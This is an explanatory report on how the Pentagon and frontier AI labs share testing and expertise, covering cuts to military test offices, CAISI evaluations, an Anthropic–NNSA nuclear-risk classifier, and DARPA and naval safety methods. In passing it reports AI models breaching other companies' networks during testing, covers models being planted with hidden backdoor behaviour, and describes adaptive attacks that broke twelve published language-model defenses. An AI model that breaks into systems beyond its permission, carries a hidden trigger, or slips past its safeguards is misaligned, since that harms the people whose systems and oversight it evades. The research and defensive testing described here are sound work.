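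Defense against drones is probably the easiest military autonomy work to justify. The target is a machine, it may arrive in seconds, and a person who has to approve every shot may be too slow. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 reflects this by waiving senior review for supervised weapons that defend a base against equipment. The employees' question was still a good one, because software that tracks a small aircraft works the same way regardless of who is on board or which side is attacking. Anduril also builds offensive systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon chose it as one of 25 companies for the second Swarm Forge event (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). No public evidence connects OpenAI's models to that work, but OpenAI's assurance covers only its own project with Anduril.

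### Drones that attack without approval

Fully autonomous drones, which choose and attack targets without human approval, are already in use, according to a New York Times report of August 24, 2026, cited by The Intercept. Machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips guides them. Nothing in that account links the software to a frontier lab, whose models normally run in data centers, not on drones.

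The labs' promise to keep their models out of fully autonomous drones does little for now to prevent such drones, because weapons makers can build them without the labs' models. The labs also give up little by making the promise, since a frontier model is more useful earlier, when headquarters staff sort through intelligence and decide what to strike.

The labs' models have already come closer to targeting than OpenAI or Anthropic proposed to go in the drone contest. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This would not break Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons if, as the military says, humans made the final decisions, but Anthropic could not check whether they did. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American strike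 that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

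## Testing and expertise shared between the Pentagon and the labs

The labs often cannot see how the military uses their models, but under the July 2025 contracts Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to trade data, briefings and staff expertise with the Pentagon. This could make civilian AI safer, because the government knows things about weapons and enemies that no company could learn on its own. The best example so far is a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with an agency of the Department of Energy. The Pentagon, meanwhile, cut about half the civilian posts in its independent testing office. When it had to replace Claude, it seems to have compared the candidates mainly by asking experienced users for their opinions.

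### What the 2025 contracts exchange

All four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision, according to the files The Intercept obtained. The labs could receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", meaning sets of test questions drawn from military work. They could also receive briefings on the Pentagon's missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the briefings was to inform how the labs develop and release their technology, so military knowledge could in principle reach civilian products. For example, a lab that learned how a foreign spy agency abuses chatbots could block that abuse for all its users.

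In return, the labs promised to give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategies and to brief it on how well their models perform and what future models are likely to do. Google would also brief the Pentagon on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead several seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

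The Pentagon hoped all this would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models, in which the military tries a model on a real problem, the lab adjusts it, and the military tries again. Repeated trials are good engineering, but they improve whatever the customer asks the lab to improve. A lab can refine a model to make fewer mistakes or to refuse less often. The Pentagon proposed the latter to OpenAI in the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording. The contract text that The Intercept quotes includes no safety standard that a refined model must meet.

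The contracts also included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs would predict the dangers of their own future products. The stated reason was that labs can anticipate the next models and help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, calls this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have contained little evidence and focused on an arms race and speculative threats to humanity's existence. She prefers independent assessment.

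The Pentagon should consult the labs, which know their unreleased models best. But a company selling a model has reason to exaggerate the power of its next version and play down the defects of the current one, so the Pentagon also needs someone who can check what the labs tell it.

### The Pentagon's AI office

In the summer of 2025, a reporter asked the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office whether and how it had vetted the four labs' models before awarding the contracts. A defense official answered that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

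Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Maven and then led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, was puzzled that the answer never mentioned test and evaluation, the military's formal process for checking that a system works and is safe enough to field. He thought the Pentagon could gain enough confidence to use a model in operations only by combining the companies' test results with its own. He also wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because with them the government could do much more than send the model questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three labs did not respond.

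Khlaaf told the same outlet that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon seemed to have spent. She accepted that some research projects need no formal evaluation but argued that experiments with these models carry their own risks. If the military trains a model further on secret data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data from the model's answers. An attacker could also plant text on the web that gives a model hidden behavior, which appears only in particular circumstances.

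The official's answer was reasonable for a prototype, since prototypes are built to find out what they can do. It became less adequate as the models moved into operations. By spring 2026 the military relied heavily on Claude inside the Maven Smart System for its classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. It is not publicly known what tests Claude had to pass first.

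The AI office has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the office to be as open with the public as it was under its old name.

### Cuts at the operational testing office

The Pentagon also has a testing office that is independent of the people who buy weapons. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

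On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function not required by law. According to Military Times (2025), he wrote that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian posts.

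Sources disagree about how many posts the office had before the cuts. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, while a letter from members of both armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 and attributes that figure to the same auditors. According to *Weapon Systems Testing*, the number of posts fell to 30 in June and rose to 45, about half the original total, by January 2026. The team that assesses cybersecurity dropped from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while the team for land warfare went from 19 to five.

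The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in 2025, down from 265 the year before. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The cuts also ended the office's contract support from a nonprofit research institute that manages its test data, and staff told the auditors they lost access to the data for about two months. The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

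The cuts probably made little difference to how the Pentagon tests a chatbot for office work. A frontier model bought as a prototype is not a major weapon program, so it may never have been on the office's list. Even weapons are outside the office's formal legal mandate if the Pentagon develops them through a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, and only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on its list in February 2026. The auditors also heard concerns that the armed services might be choosing fast routes partly to avoid the tests.

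The office matters more once a model becomes part of a weapon, such as the software that directs a drone swarm. Directive 3000.09 then requires realistic tests, and the smaller office has fewer people to question the results. Labs also have fewer examiners to learn from, and a lab could learn a great deal from people who have spent careers finding out how weapons fail in the field. The office's published findings have become harder to get too, as the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

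Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties and to pay for outside research support. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth said the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements. They also cited a standing law that requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report. Appropriators separately asked for an account, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, of how the cuts had affected testing, but the Pentagon had not submitted it by May (Military Times (2026)).

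All of these requirements concern weapons testing in general. A bipartisan Senate bill, which is not law, deals with frontier models directly. It would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

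The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body, tests frontier models more regularly than any other part of government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI's access depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated their terms to suit the new administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give the testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the model could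 do for someone who bypassed them.

The agreements allow testing on classified systems. Experts from the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). Secret knowledge about threats can therefore reach a lab that has no military contract. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, and labs are free to ignore what the testers find.

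CAISI's tests also differ from those a military commander would want. They measure whether a model could help someone harm national security, for instance by hacking. A model that knows nothing dangerous could do well on them and still be far too unreliable to sort intelligence before an airstrike.

In 2026, CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, separate from his military AI memorandum, that told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing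 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The news prompted a letter to the White House, published by Senator Budd's office (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, notes that CISA has lost a third of its workforce under Trump, along with almost every senior career leader.

The White House finalized the new voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced the tests did not say what the government would measure or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

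The NSA has a leading role in the new program, and a top official says the agency wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Few organizations are better able to judge whether an AI can hack, but the NSA also wants to use AI for hacking. While the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic was in force, the NSA was testing whether the Mythos model could break into well-protected foreign networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senior NSA officials also argued that they needed Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

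A result that alarms a safety researcher may therefore please an NSA operator. The agency could still want strict safeguards on the public version of a model, since foreign hackers might use it too. But it has little reason to ask a lab to train the ability out altogether. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to tell what the agency did ask for.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

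The clearest case of government secrets improving a civilian product involved the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic could not easily test alone whether Claude revealed dangerous nuclear information, because much of what makes such information dangerous is classified. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get hazardous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment.

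The two sides then built a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. Each side had something it could not show the other. The NNSA had to protect secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in a few steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation may be about building a nuclear weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
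2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, using examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

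In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures are good, but they are weaker evidence about false alarms than they seem. Since all the errors were missed dangers, the percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twelve chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a false alarm rate well below 3% could make the real cases hard to find among the false alarms.

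The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was on when they sent Claude dangerous prompts.

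Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other labs could copy it. Government help directly improved a civilian safety norm in this case. The work did not require a contract to support military operations, and nothing in the public account shows that the NNSA asked Anthropic to loosen Claude's rules in return. The agency wanted only to prevent misuse, so its interests matched those of the lab's safety staff. The Pentagon's interests match theirs less often, because it wants protection from dangerous models and also wants to use them.

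### Choosing a replacement for Claude

The Pentagon had a good opportunity to test frontier models rigorously in March 2026, when it needed a substitute for Claude. It began comparing models three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The testers were 25 heavy users of the Pentagon's existing AI tools across five regional military commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly others on a platform separate from Maven, according to a senior defense official who described the effort in The Star.

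The official said the Pentagon wanted to know which models users favored and which best supported military operations. The models answered the same questions differently, and users got better results by rewording their questions for each model. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but the Pentagon met less resistance to the alternatives than it had feared. The official would not reveal the metrics or any interim ranking, though the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

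The official did not mention any measure of safety. The Pentagon may have had one, since the metrics were secret and the official said it does not want to make wrong targeting decisions. But asking 25 enthusiasts is a poor way to find dangerous errors. They would notice if a model was slow or unhelpful, but if they missed a confident wrong answer, they would count it as a success. To find such errors, they would need questions whose answers they already knew, such as old intelligence problems that analysts had since solved. The benchmark datasets mentioned in the 2025 contracts could have served this purpose, if the Pentagon had compiled them.

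The comparison could also have affected the labs' behavior. If users' approval helps decide which company gets the work, a model that refuses requests or adds warnings is at a disadvantage. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems by February. A test that rewards helpfulness and doesn't penalize errors would give them a reason to loosen safeguards further.

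Switching models also carries a safety risk. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies how people come to rely too much on machines, told Scientific American that this danger could rise slightly early in the change. Users will look for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations against Iran to another model.

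ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials described the first deployments of models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). When the Pentagon announced its new classified agreements in May, the only evidence of success it gave was that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts for its AI in five months. In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren asked what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information.

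### Khlaaf and West on borrowed safety terms

Supporters of shared testing can fairly argue that labs have much to learn from the military, which has decades of experience in checking whether dangerous machines are fit for use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), however, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering but stripped them of their meaning. They say the military's own standards decline as it adopts the companies' looser versions, and they call this "safety revisionism".

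In traditional safety engineering, the public and its representatives first decide how much risk they will accept from a technology. Engineers turn that decision into a threshold and must show that a particular system stays below it in a particular use. Khlaaf and West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure risks but not decide which ones are acceptable. He suggested, for example, that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

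Engineers express such thresholds as numbers. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts in its test, which would put it at the loosest level. The comparison is rough because the classifier is only one of several safeguards, but it shows how far a good result in AI falls short of what engineers expect of a critical system.

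Khlaaf and West give two main examples of borrowed terms. A "safety case" is normally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the term for something that helps set the target. They also say labs make claims too vague to check, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. At AI labs, it usually means trying prompts until the model produces something harmful and then patching the model.

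They also object to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles does not show that a model can pick out targets.

Their evidence that this has spread to the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defense. They say it measured broad capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and that its work ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They wrote this in April 2025, before the testing office lost its staff. Almost a year later, the Pentagon asked its power users to compare models, an exercise uncomfortably close to what they had described.

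Weak military testing standards could also affect civilians, because engineers often carry military standards over into civilian systems. If the armed forces come to accept an AI that nobody has tested for a specific task, power companies and police forces may do the same.

The argument has weaknesses. Traditional methods start from a known use, but a lab releasing a general model cannot list everything that millions of people will do with it. Testing the model's capabilities is therefore sensible, and the nuclear classifier grew out of the kind of red-teaming that Khlaaf and West dismiss. They also call the labs' concerns about dangerous capabilities speculative, which is harder to defend now that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' networks during testing. Khlaaf told The Intercept that these incidents cast doubt on the labs' fitness to help the Pentagon build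 guardrails. They do, but they also show that at least one of the dangers the labs had warned about was real.

I also doubt that the labs' ideas are the main reason military testing has weakened. Hegseth justified cutting the testing office by the need for speed and efficiency, which did not depend on a lab's definition of a safety case. In the dispute over autonomous weapons, a lab made the more traditional argument. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for one specific use, though he published no failure rate to support this. The Pentagon answered that it should be free to use the model for anything lawful.

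Khlaaf and West make a stronger argument about who should decide how much risk from military AI is acceptable. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide, and they admit that this could take years or decades. Until then, the decision rests with the labs, which choose what to test before release, and with Pentagon officials, who choose what to accept. Neither the labs nor the Pentagon has published a failure rate that would rule a model out for military use.

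## Defense research and the methods of AI safety

The nuclear classifier came out of direct cooperation between an agency and a lab. Military research may also help labs by producing methods that they adopt years later, without any contract. Two such influences are well documented. Frontier labs now use safety cases, a form of argument that British defense and other hazardous industries relied on for decades. They also test their own defenses by attacking them, in a way that academics refined partly with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most other military methods are linked to the labs only by a citation, a resemblance or a recommendation.

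DARPA pays outside teams, mostly at universities and companies, to work on a problem for a few years. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning it can serve both military and civilian purposes. By 2024, about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

### Explaining a model's decisions

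An intelligence analyst whose software flags one truck out of thousands has to decide whether to trust the result, but a neural network's output comes without reasons. DARPA's Explainable AI program, or XAI, worked on this problem from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three approaches. A team could train a network to learn features that people understand, use a more structured model, or treat the model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation from how its outputs change with its inputs. Eleven teams built such systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

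The program received $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for 2020, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). One team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million (Daigle, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, 2017). DARPA told Congress that users and senior leaders had to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI. A safety researcher at a lab may instead want an explanation to find grounds for holding a model back. The two aims partly overlap, because DARPA wanted users to know when to doubt a system as well as when to trust it.

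XAI researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants and found no kind of explanation that suited everyone. An attempt to build a computer model of human explanation proved too ambitious. Some systems became more accurate when they were trained to produce explanations, although the program had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and clarity.

Network dissection is the work closest to what labs do now. Researchers use it to find what single units inside a network represent. They show the network many images in which people have outlined and named the objects, then check which parts of the images make each unit most active. If those parts mostly coincide with lamps, they label the unit a lamp detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applies the method to networks that classify images and to networks that generate them.

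DARPA's XAI program helped fund *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), along with the National Science Foundation, the Navy's research office, Google and Amazon. But the first paper on the method came out before XAI began, so DARPA was supporting an existing idea. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI study of a model with a unit for Spider-Man, cited that first paper. It also drew on earlier work at Google by Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic and lead its interpretability research. The labs' interpretability research therefore has strong civilian origins. The citation shows that OpenAI's researchers knew the academic work, but they would probably have done much the same without XAI.

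### Inputs designed to deceive

Small changes to an image can fool a neural network. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop that a carefully designed sticker could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The agency set up a program called GARD to find defenses that would work against broad categories of such attacks. In its 2019 program description, DARPA warned that developing defenses might be "significantly more difficult than designing new attacks", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019).

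Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in DARPA's GARD program, which Intel called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DARPA's *GARD* lists Google Research, IBM, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago among the participants. They released a testbed called Armory, a set of images for studying deceptive stickers, and a toolbox for attacking and defending models. The program improved the toolbox, which IBM had built before GARD, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. Google contributed sample defenses for researchers to practice on. The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024, GARD's last year, and its AI office took over some of the tools.

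Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said it was "taking a page from cryptography", according to MeriTalk. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can try to break them, and trust the ones that survive. Draper's team put its tools in a public repository (DARPA, 2021), where any lab could use them. Google's participation in GARD is documented, but that does not show that it ever tested Gemini with the tools. GARD dealt mostly with image recognition, while a lab's main worry today is text that gets a model to break its rules or hijacks an agent.

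The method that did reach the labs is the adaptive attack, in which the tester studies a defense and builds an attack specifically for it, as a real enemy would. A new filter will often work against last year's attacks because nobody designed them to beat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) credits IARPA, the research arm of the intelligence agencies, and a DARPA contract, without naming the DARPA program. Its other funders were civilian, including Google, which supported the co-author Nicholas Carlini. Carlini later joined Anthropic, and another co-author, Aleksander Mądry, went to OpenAI.

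In October 2025, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defenses for language models with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that they broke all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. This is the clearest example of defense-funded research leading to safety work at frontier labs. DARPA deserves modest credit, since it was one of several funders and the researchers were already studying the problem.

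### Machines that learn

Older safety standards assume that a system stops changing once it is in service and that a person is in control. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program tried to replace those standards for machines that learn. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the goal "continual assurance", which means continuing to check a machine's safety after it enters service. The program's budget was similar to XAI's, at $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, with $25.6 million requested for 2020. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on the program, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*.

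One project used Boeing's Deep Taxi, a system that steers an aircraft on the ground. According to the project's site, Assured Autonomy, the researchers simulated a defect in the system's learned component, and a separate monitor detected the problem and intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The monitor can do this without interpreting the neural network, because it only has to detect that the aircraft is heading somewhere it should not.

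*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that the program also produced a toolbox, safety workshops and a competition in verifying neural networks. Verification means proving that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in some range, for example that no small change in brightness makes the aircraft turn sharply. Such proofs work for small networks and precise requirements, but frontier models are far too large, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful advice. Labs run separate monitors over their models, but engineers used independent monitors long before this program, so the similarity is poor evidence that the program influenced the labs.

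DARPA's current program on AI security, SABER, is more narrowly military. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratory conditions, where they control the data. SABER is building a team to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. In February 2026 BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's *SABER* states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The Pentagon is therefore still learning how to test AI under realistic attack, and has less to teach the labs about such testing than its long experience with weapons would suggest.

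### Hazard analysis

That experience is most useful for methods that predate modern AI. After several Atlas missiles blew up in their silos in the early 1960s, the Air Force began requiring engineers to look for hazards before building a system. The Pentagon made this approach a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969 and has revised it several times since.

Suppose a supply robot could crush a soldier while reversing. Because someone could die, the standard rates the severity as "catastrophic". If engineers think the accident is unlikely but possible during the robot's life, its probability is "remote", and the two ratings together make the risk "serious". A senior official must accept a serious risk in writing before the robot goes into use.

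The engineers first try to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. They remove the hazard if possible, or change the design to reduce it. They then turn to automatic devices, such as a sensor that cuts the motor, then to warnings, such as a beeper, and finally to training and written procedures. If the sensor makes the accident "improbable", the risk drops to "medium" and a less senior manager can accept it. By this ordering, a lab's usage policy is among its weakest protections, because it works only if people follow it.

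The standard treats software differently because past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. Engineers assess how bad the result could be and how much control the software has, rather than estimating the probability of failure. Software that could kill someone before anyone can intervene gets the most rigorous testing. Labs could apply the same rule to AI agents, whose failure rates are also hard to estimate and whose autonomy varies widely.

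In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis framework that the company had built for Codex, a model that writes computer code. Hazard analysis was already routine in civilian nuclear power, aviation and railways, so OpenAI did not need a military customer to learn it.

### Submarines and aircraft carriers

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program probably has the best safety record of any military effort that AI researchers might copy. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board, most likely after a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded in. Tests had found that about 14% of the brazed joints sampled were substandard, but the submarine sailed anyway.

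The Navy started SUBSAFE that December. The program covers only what keeps the sea out and what brings a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part it covers, the shipyard must produce evidence that someone else can check, such as a material certificate or an inspection record for a weld. If the record is missing, the part does not count as safe, however good it looks. A separate authority controls the technical requirements, so the officer responsible for cost and schedule can't waive one alone.

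Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates the program's effect, because many of the boats lost early on were primitive. The Navy lost only three between the end of the Second World War and 1963, and flooding from a bad joint sank only one of them. But even at that postwar rate of three in 18 years, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. SUBSAFE surely deserves some of the credit, along with better designs and training.

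No frontier lab is known to have copied SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. A lab could require checkable evidence for every safeguard and give someone outside the product team the power to stop a release. Deciding which parts of a system the rules should cover would be much harder for a lab than for the Navy, because engineers know how seawater gets into a submarine but do not know all the ways a model can fail.

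Aircraft carriers interested social scientists because accidents are rare even though planes land seconds apart on a crowded, moving deck, young sailors do much of the work, and the crew changes constantly. In a 1987 article for the *Naval War College Review*, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts attributed this record to habits such as having several people watch the same operation and letting even junior sailors halt a landing. Researchers came to call such groups high-reliability organizations. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, which could have wrecked a jet engine. The carrier sent its planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and held a ceremony the next day to commend the sailor.

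*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, recommends these habits to AI developers. Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety, which makes influence plausible but does not show that xAI changed anything. The theory is also open to dispute. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces, which also looked highly reliable, and found a series of close calls. Some units had played them down or failed to learn from them, partly because discipline and secrecy made bad news easy to hide. A lab has its own reasons to hide bad news, so it would need to copy the carrier's practice of rewarding people who report mistakes, not just its chain of command.

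### How a safety case works

Britain developed the safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for one specific use, after a series of disasters. A 1957 fire at Windscale, a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, led to a licensing system for civilian reactors. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases. Operators had to explain why a platform's fire doors and other protections were enough, not just show an inspector that they had them. The Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for military equipment in the 1990s.

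Imagine a hospital that wants an AI model to draft the letters patients take home, which list their medicines and doses:

1. **The claim.** The hospital and its regulator decide that a wrong dose may reach a patient in no more than one letter in 100,000. They choose this number before seeing any test results, and it applies to one version of the model in one hospital.

2. **The argument.** A wrong dose reaches a patient only if the model writes one and a checking program, which compares each letter with the prescription record, misses it.

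3. **The evidence.** In 20,000 test letters, the model writes 10 wrong doses, or one in 2,000. Engineers then plant 1,000 wrong doses in other letters, and the checker misses 10, or one in 100.

4. **The calculation.** Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong dose in 200,000 letters, half the permitted rate.

5. **The challenge.** An independent reviewer points out that the multiplication assumes the checker catches the model's own mistakes as easily as planted ones. She runs it on the model's 10 real errors, and it misses one, for a drug with an unusual name. If the checker misses one in ten real errors, wrong doses will reach patients in one letter in 20,000, five times the limit. Ten errors are a tiny sample, but the hospital has to show that the letters are safe, and now it cannot.

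6. **The repair.** The hospital blocks any letter with a drug that the checker does not recognize, and repeats the tests. When the supplier replaces the model, the old error rate no longer counts and the hospital has to measure it again.

The reviewer's challenge applies to AI labs too. A lab may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter in case it doesn't. But one clever prompt might defeat both, in which case multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail.

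Frontier labs have openly borrowed the use of safety cases. Anthropic said in October 2024 that safety cases had inspired how it assesses models and safeguards, and a month later it published sketches of them for more dangerous future models. Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the term, though more loosely than Khlaaf and West think it should. Britain's AI Security Institute has encouraged labs to write safety cases and has published templates. The credit belongs to hazardous industries in general, because defense was only one of several that developed the method and no military contract brought it to the labs.

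Labs have found it fairly easy to argue that a model is too weak to cause a given disaster even if it tries. That argument stops working as models improve. A lab must then show that its safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted, and labs have no settled way to measure either.

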